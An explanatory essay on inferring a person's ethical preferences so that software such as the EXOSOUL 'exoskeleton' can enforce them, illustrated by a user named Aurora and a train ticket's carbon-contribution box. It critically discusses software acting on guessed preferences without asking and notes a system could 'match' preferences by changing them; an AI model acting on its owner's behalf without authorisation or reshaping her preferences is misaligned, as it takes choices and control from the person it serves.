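# Inferring a person's ethical preferences so that software can enforce them

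## What would software that enforces a person's ethics have to know?

Inferring a person's ethical preferences means working out, from what the person says and does, which actions they regard as right, wrong or owed to others, and recording the result in a form that software can use. This is useful because people let software book, buy and consent for them, and some of those decisions are moral, though mostly minor. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*: whether to switch off an ad blocker on an independent newspaper's site, offer an earlier slot at a public office to a man in a wheelchair, turn down the thermostat, or suggest ethically sourced goods over cheaper ones. Lives are not at stake in these cases, unlike in the self-driving-car dilemmas that take up much of the writing on machine ethics. The law mostly leaves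 these choices open, and decent people make them differently, so a manufacturer cannot build in one answer that suits everybody.

In *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*, Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) set out the research problem for EXOSOUL, a project funded by the University of L'Aquila in Italy. They argued that users still feel unprotected despite the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They proposed giving each citizen a "software exoskeleton", a personal layer of software that stands between its owner and other systems and "disallows or adapts" interactions that would be wrong by the owner's own ethics. They saw three challenges. The first was to define the scope for citizens' ethical preferences and to infer those preferences. The second was to treat privacy as part of ethics, using data that carry their own rules of use.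 The third was to automatically generate the connecting components ("ethical actuators") that enforce the preferences. The second and third both need the preferences as an input, so if the inferred preferences were wrong, the software would enforce the wrong ethics.

### One ticket, one box

Suppose Aurora, EXOSOUL's imagined citizen, tells an assistant to book a 100-euro train ticket. The last screen of the form has an optional box that adds 5 euros as a contribution to decarbonisation. (The ticket site is an example from Donati and colleagues; the prices are only for illustration.) *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022) had already used ticking such a box as its example of a moral preference. The assistant can fill in nearly everything else from existing records, such as the name from an account and the date from a calendar, but those records don't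 contain Aurora's answer to the box.

The software first has to recognize the box as an ethical choice. The booking site presents it as an optional extra, like a seat reservation or travel insurance, and the form may do nothing to distinguish it. This is the problem of scope, or which choices the software should apply Aurora's ethics to. If the software misses the box, the mistake is easy to overlook because the site's default setting still determines whether Aurora pays.

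Paola Inverardi, a computer scientist on the project, describes this fallback in her essay *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*. When a user's own ethics are not apparent, the system follows the law and whatever default ethics its producer gave it. Her example is a system that manages a queue strictly in order of arrival. The developer may well think this is fair, but it stops people from giving up their place to an older woman, as they could in an ordinary queue.

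Once the software has recognised the choice, it consults Aurora's ethical profile, the stored record from which it predicts her ethical preferences. Donati and colleagues describe the profile as a set of rules, each of which pairs a kind of situation with the action she would tend to take. If one of the rules covers carbon contributions on train tickets, it more or less settles the choice. Usually the profile will contain nothing so exact, but it may include a year-old answer about flights, a habit of buying second-hand clothes, or a refusal to round up a supermarket bill for charity.

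So the software has to predict Aurora's answer, and for that it needs to know about her circumstances as well as about her. Her answer might depend on whether she or her employer is paying for the ticket, whether the money goes to something she would think worthwhile, and whether she feels that somebody who takes the train has already done her part. The software works from a description of the circumstances, which researchers in this area call the setting, and that description has to include whichever of these facts would change her answer. The designer has to guess in advance which ones they are.

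Sometimes the software needs to know a fact about someone other than its user. In another of Inverardi's cases, two self-driving rental cars with one passenger each head for the same parking space, and the makers' default gives it to the nearer car. The passenger in the farther car is in weak health and has chosen to disclose it. The passenger in the nearer car has a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances) to be generous to people in weak health, so the nearer car gives way. Without the disclosure, the nearer car would have taken the space even if the software had a flawless profile of its passenger.

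After the prediction, the assistant either acts or stops to ask its owner, but the asking is less well worked out than one might expect. In the formal model of Donati and colleagues, the component that turns a profile into behaviour is a function that takes a setting and a set of available actions and always returns one of those actions. When no stored rule fits exactly, they leave the procedure to the designers or the user. The options they mention include doing nothing, picking an action at random, and following the stored rule whose setting is closest, but not asking the owner. For Aurora's box, doing nothing means leaving it at the site's default, and picking at random means leaving her money and, to a small degree, her ethics to chance. A designer could easily add "ask" as an output, but the software would then need a measure of confidence in its prediction and a threshold below which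 it stops. The distance between settings might serve as a rough measure.

### What Aurora says and what Aurora does

An ethical preference is a person's preference between actions that rests on what they regard as right, wrong or owed to others. Aurora may leave the box empty because her rent is due, or because she thinks that such contributions let transport companies put off cutting their own emissions. Only the second reason makes her preference ethical. The act looks the same either way, but the difference matters for the software because, if her employer were paying, Aurora would probably tick the box in the first case but not in the second.

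Elicitation is any procedure for finding out a person's preferences, whether by questions, comparisons or observation. Aurora's declared preferences come from what she says, for instance in a questionnaire like the one the EXOSOUL researchers developed, while her revealed preferences come from what she does. Donati and colleagues use decision theory's definition of revealed preference, in which a person prefers one option to another exactly when they pick it every time they get the chance.

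Read literally, this definition is very strict. If Aurora has ticked the box on nine trips out of ten, she has no preference for paying or for not paying. Working software would have to relax "every time" to something like "usually", and someone would have to decide how often is enough. The definition also doesn't mention reasons, so it doesn't distinguish between the two Auroras who leave the box empty.

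Declarations have a different weakness. Someone who says "I care about the climate" has not said how much they would pay to reduce emissions. A test prompt in the 2025 paper *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* illustrates this. It asks for a choice among four return flights from New York to Los Angeles, to be answered with a single letter. The flight with the lowest emissions, 410 kg of CO2, costs $400, $420 or $440 depending on the version of the prompt. The cheapest alternative costs $400 and emits 450 kg. At $400, the cleaner flight involves no trade-off because it costs no more than any other. At $420 the traveller pays an extra 50 cents for each kilogram avoided, and at $440 a dollar. In those two versions, any answer implies a value for how much avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth to the traveller, but the prompt contains nothing about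 the traveller's views.

### Recommending and enforcing

Donati and colleagues want to predict what a person would do in situations the person has not yet faced. They mention both recommending the predicted behaviour and having the software carry it out autonomously. Both can use the same profile, but a mistake matters far less in a recommendation than in an autonomous action.

Suppose that the profile is right about Aurora nine times in ten, and that she makes forty bookings a year. If the assistant only recommends, she sees about four bad suggestions a year and can reverse each in a few seconds. If it enforces, meaning that it carries out, blocks or alters actions in her name based on the profile, the same error rate produces about four acts a year that she would not have chosen, and she may never find out which ones. Five euros is a trivial loss, but the railway's records will show that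 Aurora declined or agreed to contribute, and as far as anyone else can tell, she made that decision herself.

Enforcement also makes the evidence about a person's preferences less reliable. Each time Aurora accepts or overrules a suggestion, the system gains new evidence about her preferences. Once the software ticks the box itself, her booking history records the software's choice instead of hers. If the system then counts that tick as a revealed preference, it will become more confident in its own guess without having learned anything about Aurora.

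If the assistant asked Aurora about every optional box, everything she does online would become as tedious as dealing with cookie banners. European law requires websites to let users choose which tracking they consent to, but Inverardi complains that sites present the choice in a way that is complex and slow even for an expert, and that often comes down to accepting or not accepting. Aurora would soon approve the assistant's suggestions without reading them. The software would then in effect be enforcing its own choices, while she appeared to have agreed to them. So if delegation is to save any effort, the software has to settle some of these choices alone. *On the Elicitation of Privacy and Ethics Preferences of Mobile Users* (Migliarini, Scoccia and colleagues, 2020) proposes a phone module capable of "automatically inferring, applying and enforcing user choices", from time-consuming chores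 to sensitive ethical decisions.

The EXOSOUL project's description says user control could help with liability for autonomous systems, because responsibility would pass to users "according to their specified ethics", which could relieve producers of it. That seems reasonable if Aurora has specified her ethics, but the project plans to infer them. If the software misreads a few of her answers and gives away her parking space, it is hard to see why she should be held responsible for a view she neither holds nor stated. For the argument to work, she would at least need to have read and approved her profile.

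### Between the user and the system

In a talk in Pisa, Inverardi (2021) drew the architecture as a chain, with the user at one end, the exoskeleton in the middle and autonomous systems at the other end. The exoskeleton holds the user's soft ethics (roughly, personal moral choices within the law). The autonomous systems have to respect hard ethics, the legal and shared norms that bind everyone. The project leaves the exoskeleton's physical form open. It could be anything from a software library on the owner's devices to an interface that she "wears", eventually perhaps on a chip in her body.

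The exoskeleton would work in two ways. In a machine such as a car, an ethical actuator would intercept commands between the part that decides and the part that moves, and block those that the passenger's preferences rule out. For personal data, the project proposes "active data", which come with mechanisms that govern how the data are used and shared and can destroy the data, depending on what other systems do with them. The project would also generate these mechanisms from the owner's preferences.

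None of this would work with a closed system. The ticket site has to let outside software find and tick the box, and the rental car has to accept instructions from its passenger's exoskeleton. EXOSOUL therefore expects to produce requirements for the makers of such systems, and its citizens would deal only with the part of the digital world that accepts them. The hope is that this will break the producers' monopoly over how people interact with their systems. It could also leave Aurora unable to book a train online if only one railway serves her town and its site does not comply.

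Other people's exoskeletons complicate this further. One of the project's research questions is how to coordinate users with different ethics to prevent deadlocks. A deadlock could arise even between people with the same ethics. In the parking case, if both passengers are generous and both cars give way, the space stays empty.

Most of this is still a plan. Donati and colleagues offer a formal model but generated no data for it, and the software profile is something they ultimately want to build. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) gives one reason for the slow progress, which is that designers cannot finish eliciting people's ethics in advance because it is hard to profile people accurately by their moral preferences. It suggests having AI infer the preferences continuously, while people use the system. Such a profile could follow Aurora as her views change. It could also infer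 something between one journey and the next that makes it stop ticking the box, and she would have no occasion to object unless the software told her.

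## What is an ethical preference, and which kind should the software act on?

"What does Aurora want done about the 5-euro box?" can mean at least five things, and she can give a different answer to each.

1. What would she do? Leave the box empty. She books in a hurry and has skipped it on most of her trips.
2. What does she think one ought to do? Pay. In her view, anyone who can spare 5 euros should.
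3. What does she want software to do for her? Tick the box, but stop once it has spent 15 euros in a month.
4. What does she want everyone's software to do? Ask first. She doesn't think a program should give away strangers' money, since some of them are poorer than she is.
5. What would she want on reflection? To give the money to something else. If she looked into the railway's scheme, she would learn that it pays for tree planting that was going ahead anyway, and she would rather support a campaign for night trains.

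These answers don't contradict each other. Aurora can expect to skip the box in her hurry and still think she ought to pay. She uses the monthly limit to fit that view into her budget. She can't yet say what she would want on reflection, because it depends on a fact about tree planting that she hasn't learned.

Her booking history shows her skipping the box, but she does so out of haste, which isn't an ethical preference. Her view that one ought to pay is ethical, but she can hold it without having agreed to let a program spend her money on it. Researchers don't always make clear which kind of preference they mean. Donati and colleagues model what she would do, while EXOSOUL aims to enforce a citizen's own ethics, which fits better with what she thinks is right or what she wants done for her.

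### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

The best-known evidence that people's answers to such questions differ comes from research on self-driving cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published the following year. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded those who failed an easy question about the scenario (typically a tenth). In the central scenario, a car is about to hit a group of pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger.

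In the first survey, 76% of the 182 respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and their median answer was 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved, so respondents weren't simply praising self-sacrifice.

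Respondents were reluctant to buy such a car themselves. In the third survey, 259 people imagined a second person in the car with them, in some versions a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. But their stated likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both had a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

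The fourth survey comes closest to asking the same person Aurora's separate questions. Each of 267 respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, once by how moral each algorithm was, once by how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and once by how likely they would be to buy a car with it. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for purchase.

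Respondents also distinguished between welcoming such cars on the road and having the law require them. In the fifth survey (376 people), the median morality rating for the sacrifice was 70, but average agreement with enforcing it by law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties. A person may hope that others choose something without wanting it forced on them, so what they want everyone's software to do is two separate questions.

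Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone is better off if all cars minimise casualties, but each buyer is even better off if their own car protects its passengers instead, so a respondent can consistently hold all these views. The medians describe the group, so it is less clear how many individuals held them all. The surveys also didn't establish why people wanted the protective car. Respondents rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a relative on board than when they imagined themselves alone. Self-interest may have affected their moral judgement, or they may sincerely believe that people owe more to their own children than to strangers. Only that belief would belong in an ethical profile. The respondents also weren't actually buying a car. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) urges caution about early conclusions from surveys of this kind,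 and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap in purchase intentions might not last.

### Which answer has authority?

Several philosophers and economists have tried to say which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished "subjective" from "ethical" preferences in his 1955 essay *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He called them personal and moral preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences give everybody's interests the same weight, and they guide a person's thinking only when she makes herself take an impartial view.

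To find her moral preference, Aurora would imagine two societies, one where travellers pay the contribution and one where they don't. She would then choose between them as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, from a commuter short of money to a farmer whose fields flood. With n people whose levels of well-being are U₁ to Uₙ, a rational chooser in that position picks the society with the higher average:

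W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This tests a standard for a whole society, so its result is closer to what Aurora wants everyone's software to do than to what she wants from her own. It is also a problem for the idea of a personal profile. Harsanyi expected people's moral preferences to coincide in theory, provided they agreed on the facts about everybody's well-being. A perfect record of Aurora's moral preferences would then be a record of everyone's, except where people disagreed about those facts. Her belief that she owes more to her parents than to strangers wouldn't count as moral, though most people would say it is.

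The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought the distinction was an advance, but *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts his objection that it gives no basis for choosing when the two orderings call for different acts. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen criticized economists who use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

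Sen's argument relies on three kinds of motive, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists as self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Aurora acts from self-interest if she keeps her 5 euros. She acts from sympathy if thinking about flooded homes distresses her and paying relieves the distress. She acts from commitment if she pays because she thinks she should, even though it leaves her no better off. The booking record doesn't show whether she paid from sympathy or commitment, but her motive could affect whether she keeps paying. If floods dropped out of the news, she might well stop if her motive was sympathy, but she would continue if it was commitment.

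Sen proposed ranking a person's preference rankings to make room for moral judgement. Aurora might rank her options one way to save money and another way to protect the climate. She might judge it better to act on the climate ranking and still act on the other. Sen's proposal describes her situation well, but her judgement that one ranking is better doesn't by itself give a program permission to impose it on her.

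The philosopher Harry Frankfurt expressed a similar idea in terms of desire. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" describes an addict who wants the drug, wants not to take it, and wants the desire not to take it to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt called this last desire a second-order volition. Another addict has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on, and Frankfurt called such a person a wanton.

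If Aurora is like the unwilling addict, and regrets each time that she let haste get the better of her, then software that ticks the box gives her what she wants to want. If she installs the software for this purpose, she is governing her own conduct, but if a program infers that she disapproves of her haste and starts paying, she has had no part in it. Second-order volitions also needn't be ethical, since a person can want to want to concentrate on work. Aurora probably has no second-order volitions at all about many of the optional boxes on the internet.

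In *“Moral” as a preference label*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong applied this kind of thinking to software that infers preferences. He argued that designers shouldn't hard-code the priority of human rights over a taste for Abba or avocados, because people already label some of their preferences "moral" and have a meta-preference that those preferences should get more weight. How much more varies from person to person. Software would therefore have to learn whether Aurora labels the carbon contribution "moral" and how much that label counts for her against rent or convenience.

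Armstrong wanted a method whose results hardly change whether or not a borderline preference gets the label. This is feasible when the label only adds some weight, but much harder when software enforces the labelled preferences and ignores the rest, because one doubtful classification then decides whether Aurora pays.

Informed-preference views favour what a person would want on reflection. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, used the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works best. Ron would choose medicine A if he knew the facts, so that is his informed preference. Harsanyi also discussed a drug addict who decides, after careful thought, that she should quit, but who seldom resists the urge. He took her considered decision as her real preference, provided she seemed serious about it, for instance because she sought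 medical help.

Unlike the addict, who has reached a decision that other people can find out, Aurora hasn't thought about the tree-planting scheme. Harsanyi accepted that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. To act on hers, the software would have to estimate what a better-informed Aurora would choose, and she couldn't easily dispute the estimate, since any objection might only show that she was still ill-informed. It would be simpler for the software to tell her about the trees and let her decide.

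### Six targets for an aligned system

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people want or as they should, face the same choice on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things such a system could follow. The middle column of the table applies them to Aurora's box.

| Target | At Aurora's box | Objection in Gabriel |
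|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Told to tick every carbon box, it pays again whenever a booking fails and restarts | Literal obedience, as with King Midas and his golden touch |
| Expressed intentions | It sees that she meant once per journey | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and people can't supply one for every case |
| Revealed preferences | It leaves the box empty, as she usually has | Many motives fit the same behaviour, and people make bad choices |
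| Informed preferences | It skips the tree planting | It needs a correction to what people actually prefer, and still permits unethical ends |
| Interest or well-being | It keeps her 5 euros | An act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values | It pays, because she thinks people who can afford it should | Somebody must decide which values, and whose |

Gabriel preferred values, partly because principles can let a person direct the system while limiting what it may do to others. EXOSOUL similarly places personal ethics within shared legal norms. As the row on interest shows, an assistant that looked after only Aurora's interests would override many of her ethical preferences, because they often require her to give something up.

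Gabriel was concerned mainly with one person directing one agent, so his list doesn't include what Aurora wants everyone's software to do. He did discuss preferences about other people's conduct, and warned that a system that counted them automatically could restrict those people's freedom. If an exoskeleton acts only for its owner, this is a good reason to treat her views about everyone's software only as evidence of her values.

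What Aurora wants software to do for her seems to be the best candidate for software to enforce, because only that answer authorises it to act. She can think that people ought to pay, or wish she were someone who did, without having authorised a program to pay for her. Her other answers help to predict what she would authorise, and they can give the software a reason to check with her, for example when she has told it to pay into a scheme that turns out to be useless. The weakness is that she has given instructions for very few of the choices she will face. For the rest, the software can only guess what she would permit, and even a good guess doesn't give it permission. She might not mind a guess when only 5 euros are at stake, and she could say in advance how far she is willing to let it guess.

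### Preferences and the values behind them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more radical objection, that preferences of any kind are the wrong thing for software to follow. Mathematically, a preference is an ordering of two options. It can represent a disposition to choose one of them, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour, but it never includes the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without the reason, a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways that she would endorse.

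Suppose two train passengers both tick a box to add a carbon contribution to their fare. One does so because she thinks people should pay for the damage they cause, and the other because he likes helping good projects. If the railway then replaces the contribution with a donation to a children's hospital, he will still tick the box, but she won't, because the donation doesn't pay for any damage she caused.

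Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "values" to mean the concepts behind such reasons, like honesty or helpfulness, which both describe an act and evaluate it. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each value that applies, then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, in a way that depends on the circumstances, and finally decides. Sometimes she cannot weigh them. In their example, someone is choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a single number, so one option must be better or the two equal.

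They conclude that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Such an assistant would respect the values behind its user's requests, admit uncertainty about her preferences, and leave hard choices to her.

Someone who defends preferences can reply that much of this criticism is aimed at utility functions. A designer can store preferences with gaps in them, using methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list, and have the software ask Aurora when it reaches a gap. The designer can also include reasons in the descriptions of the options, so that "pay for damage I caused" and "help a good project" become different options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this will always work. For example, judging whether an act is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do, which takes more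 than reading off a feature.

Another reply is Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, under which only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good or bad for her. He accepted that people can want things that are bad for them, but took this to mean that those wants conflict with their own deeper preferences. If the software instead follows a standard negotiated by other people, Aurora may end up with an assistant built on an idea of good help that she never accepted. The principle concerns what is good for her, so it doesn't settle what she may do to others, but the law already limits that.

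The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, and that matching preferences can be adequate in narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where there are no sharp moral dilemmas and people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing Aurora's ticket seems to be such a task, but building her whole ethical profile is not. The profile is supposed to apply what the software learned from flights and shopping to trains, and they expect models of context-specific preferences to generalise badly. Their concession supports a separate model for each kind of choice more than a single profile of a person's ethics.

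### Preferences that the question creates

All of this assumes that Aurora has a preference before anyone asks, but she may not. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue that people construct many of their preferences when they have to answer or choose, out of whatever considerations come to mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on this work to argue that preferences follow from reasons and values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the point to AI systems, arguing that people form preferences partly through their interaction with the system. If so, a system could match its user's preferences perfectly by changing them.

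If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, Aurora may not have an answer before she is asked, but software could still infer something about her preferences. Their claim covers many preferences, not all, and she may have settled years ago that she won't fly within Europe. Where she has no settled view, she would construct one from her values and her habitual ways of weighing them. Software could try to learn these and work out the range of answers she might give. If she would tick the box under every reasonable wording, the software can infer her preference fairly confidently. If her answer depends on the wording, she has no firm preference, which is also worth recording.

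Constructed preferences are less of a problem if the software acts on what Aurora wants it to do for her than if it acts on the other kinds of preference. A prediction or a report of her moral views is wrong if it doesn't match something that was already there, whereas an instruction can be valid even if she made up her mind only when the software asked. The danger is that whoever writes the question then influences her instruction. Aurora might well agree to 5 euros a trip but refuse 200 euros a year, even though they are the same amount at forty bookings a year, so a fair question would show her both figures.

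## Which choices should the software's scope include?

However fairly the software words its question about the carbon contribution, the answer covers only carbon contributions. Aurora's assistant will meet hundreds of other choices, and each time it first has to settle whether her ethics should come into it at all. A choice belongs in the software's scope only if four things are true of it. Aurora regards it as ethical. She may settle it herself, lawfully and without being unfair to anyone. The software can recognise it. And she is willing to delegate it. If E, H, R and D are the sets of choices that meet each condition, then

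scope = E ∩ H ∩ R ∩ D

where ∩ stands for the overlap between sets.

Nobody controls all four. Only Aurora can say what belongs in E and D. Legislators decide much of H, and the people a choice affects have a claim to a say in the rest of H. R depends on engineers and on how much a website discloses, so better engineering enlarges R but not the other three.

### Six choices on one trip

Suppose Aurora asks the assistant to book a weekend by train for herself and her friend Marta. The booking involves six choices.

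| Choice | Ethical to Aurora? | Hers to settle? | Does the software flag it? | Will she delegate it? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 euros for decarbonisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Window or aisle seat | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The 9:10 train, which runs with replacement staff during a strike, or the 9:40 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No (missed) |
| Phone ticket ("go paperless, save trees") or paper ticket | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (false alarm) |
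| Let researchers use Marta's travel data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give up a seat on the full return train to someone on the waiting list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The assistant handles four of these choices properly. It ticks the carbon box, picks the seat according to Aurora's ordinary tastes, leaves decisions about Marta's data to Marta, and asks Aurora about the return seat.

Aurora thinks it is wrong to ride a train that is breaking a strike, but the form shows only times and prices, so the assistant chooses the cheaper 9:10 without detecting the strike. This could happen even if her profile recorded her view on strikes perfectly. In the formal model of Donati and colleagues, a setting is a list of true-or-false variables, such as "private property" or "no one observing", which designers choose to suit the application. If they include no variable for strikes, the software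 cannot represent what Aurora objects to.

Choosing the phone ticket is the opposite mistake. Because the site has a line about trees, the software treats the ticket format as an environmental question, applies Aurora's climate rule and declines the paper ticket. Aurora has never connected tickets with ethics. She prints them because her phone tends to die by the evening.

Even a good classifier may well raise more false alarms than correct flags, because most optional choices online aren't ethical matters for anyone. Suppose Aurora's software encounters 1,000 optional choices a year, and she would regard 50 of them as ethical matters. If it flags 90% of those 50 and only 5% of the other 950, it raises 45 correct flags and about 48 false ones, and misses five ethical choices. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever ethical choices are rare. A designer can reduce false alarms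 by raising the threshold for flagging, but the software will then miss more ethical choices.

A choice can also enter or leave the software's scope while the screen looks the same. If Aurora's employer pays for the ticket, the carbon contribution is no longer hers alone to decide. If Marta agrees to share her data, Aurora's assistant may pass it on. Aurora might also delegate the choice of return seats after the software has guessed her answer correctly every time for a year.

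### What people moralise

The set E is hard to define because people draw the line between ethics and taste in different places. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on attitudes that people see as based on a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. These moral convictions differ psychologically from religious beliefs and from attitudes that are merely strong. People regard their moral convictions as universally and objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on these convictions.

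So software can't find E by measuring how strongly Aurora prefers something. She may always insist on a window seat and regard that as purely a matter of taste, while her weak preference for the 9:40 may be a moral one.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventions by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. Even young children tend to say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that calling the teacher by her first name is fine if she agrees. Software could ask its owner a similar question. If Aurora would happily go ahead of others in a queue at an office that had no rule about turns, order of arrival is a convention to her, and she would probably let the office's own system manage the queue.

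People also change which choices they treat as moral questions. Paul Rozin, another psychologist, used "moralisation" for the process that turns a preference into a value, with smoking and meat-eating among his best-known examples. Somebody might give up meat for her health and years later come to think that eating it is wrong. Her shopping doesn't change, but the choice has entered E. The reverse also happens, and Skitka and colleagues list demoralisation alongside moralisation among their topics. A scope that Aurora approved once will therefore go out of date, and her purchases may not show it.

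In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) studied how often ethical matters come up in ordinary life and what they are about. For three days, they sent each of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada, aged 18 to 68, five signals a day at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. At each signal, participants reported on a smartphone whether, in the past hour, they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act, and described any such act in their own words.

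Participants sent in 13,240 reports, and 28.9% mentioned such an event (15.3% a moral act and 13.6% an immoral one). These figures overstate how often a person faces an ethical choice, since they include things that participants only saw, suffered or heard about. But participants could report only what had struck them as moral or immoral, so the study can't measure how many choices they would have called ethical if somebody had pointed them out. Aurora, for example, would not have reported the strike train unless she had heard about the strike.

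The researchers then sorted the descriptions by content. About half concerned care or harm (50.6%), followed by fairness (13.9%), honesty (12.8%), authority (5.6%), sanctity (5.2%), loyalty (4.8%), self-discipline (3.8%) and liberty (3.3%). Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often than conservatives did, while conservatives more often mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity. These differences were modest (Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.18), and Hofmann and colleagues describe them as a matter of nuance. Religious and nonreligious participants reported committing moral and immoral acts about equally often. A person's politics or religion would therefore be a poor basis for guessing which choices her software should cover.

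### A list of domains or an open scope

The scope could start from a psychologist's list of what morality is about. Moral foundations theory has five headings, each a value paired with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. A later version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Morality as cooperation, a rival theory, treats morality as a set of biological and cultural responses to recurring problems of cooperation in human social life, with domains such as family, group, fairness and property. Software could flag every choice that involves one of the headings.

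This approach is attractive because the list is finite, engineers can test how well their software applies it, and it works on the first day, before the owner has answered any questions. In the everyday-life study, the five original foundations accounted for 80.1% of the events that participants described, which is respectable for a theory that nobody designed for this purpose. The rest concerned honesty, self-discipline and liberty. Omitting honesty would be a bad choice for an assistant that regularly fills in forms.

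Adding headings fixes that, but a longer list doesn't show which of the flagged choices a given owner sees as moral. *Values in Context* (2025) compared moral foundations with moral conviction and concluded that moral foundations theory may be better at predicting which side people take than whether they see their position as moral. Some foundations, such as authority, may reflect convention more than morality. The software needs to know which side Aurora takes once a choice is in scope, but setting the scope requires knowing whether she sees the choice as moral at all, and the foundations seem weaker at predicting that.

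The EXOSOUL researchers considered both theories for their questionnaire but rejected them. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons. The researchers object to the assumption that morality is always a matter of social interaction, because a person can judge that she has acted wrongly when she is alone or in her dealings with animals. They also think that sorting preferences into domains limits each preference to the domain in which the person expressed it, and leaves open whether it applies elsewhere. Both objections stem from a wish not to measure people against a predetermined standard of conduct.

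The objection about social interaction counts more against morality as cooperation than against moral foundations, since a person can violate purity while alone. The everyday-life data give the objection some support, because participants spontaneously described acts of self-discipline and lapses from it as moral matters, and many such acts concern nobody else. The objection about domains is weaker. Dropping the headings removes one assumption about how far preferences extend, but it doesn't show that a preference about flights extends to trains. The designers must then supply another assumption, such as a measure of similarity between settings.

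The EXOSOUL alternative is also less open than it sounds, because the researchers choose which situations to ask about. They set out to record people's inclinations in contexts "that we would judge to be morally loaded", and they wrote thirteen scenarios on that basis. They compare this to Alan Turing's treatment of intelligence, in which we count certain responses as intelligent in certain contexts without a general definition. That seems a sensible way to write a questionnaire, but a participant who sees a moral issue that none of the researchers thought of has no chance to mention it.

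A fully open scope, in which only the owner decides what to include, would avoid this but would have to start empty. Aurora can't list in advance everything she would object to, and nobody told her about the strike train. It is probably most practical to combine the two approaches, so that the software finds candidates using a generous list of domains and the owner corrects the list. The first time the software flags a ticket format, Aurora could tell it that this isn't an ethical matter to her. When she reads about the strike, she could add strikes. Each correction would take some effort, but it would apply to a kind of choice, so she should need to make fewer over time.

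### Hard ethics and soft ethics

The limits on the scope so far have come from Aurora and her software. The next limit, H, involves everybody else. The EXOSOUL researchers draw it using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) calls ethics "hard" insofar as it helps to make, shape or change the law. His examples include the moral case against apartheid legislation and the case for Iceland's law on equal pay. Soft ethics covers the same values, rights and duties, but concerns what people ought to do over and above existing regulation, without going against it or around it.

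Floridi distinguishes soft ethics from hard ethics by what "ought" implies. Both accept that "ought" implies "can", since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In soft ethics, "ought" also implies "may", so if Aurora ought to do something, the law permits it. In hard ethics, "ought" doesn't imply "may". Floridi calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the Black passenger who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger although the law required it.

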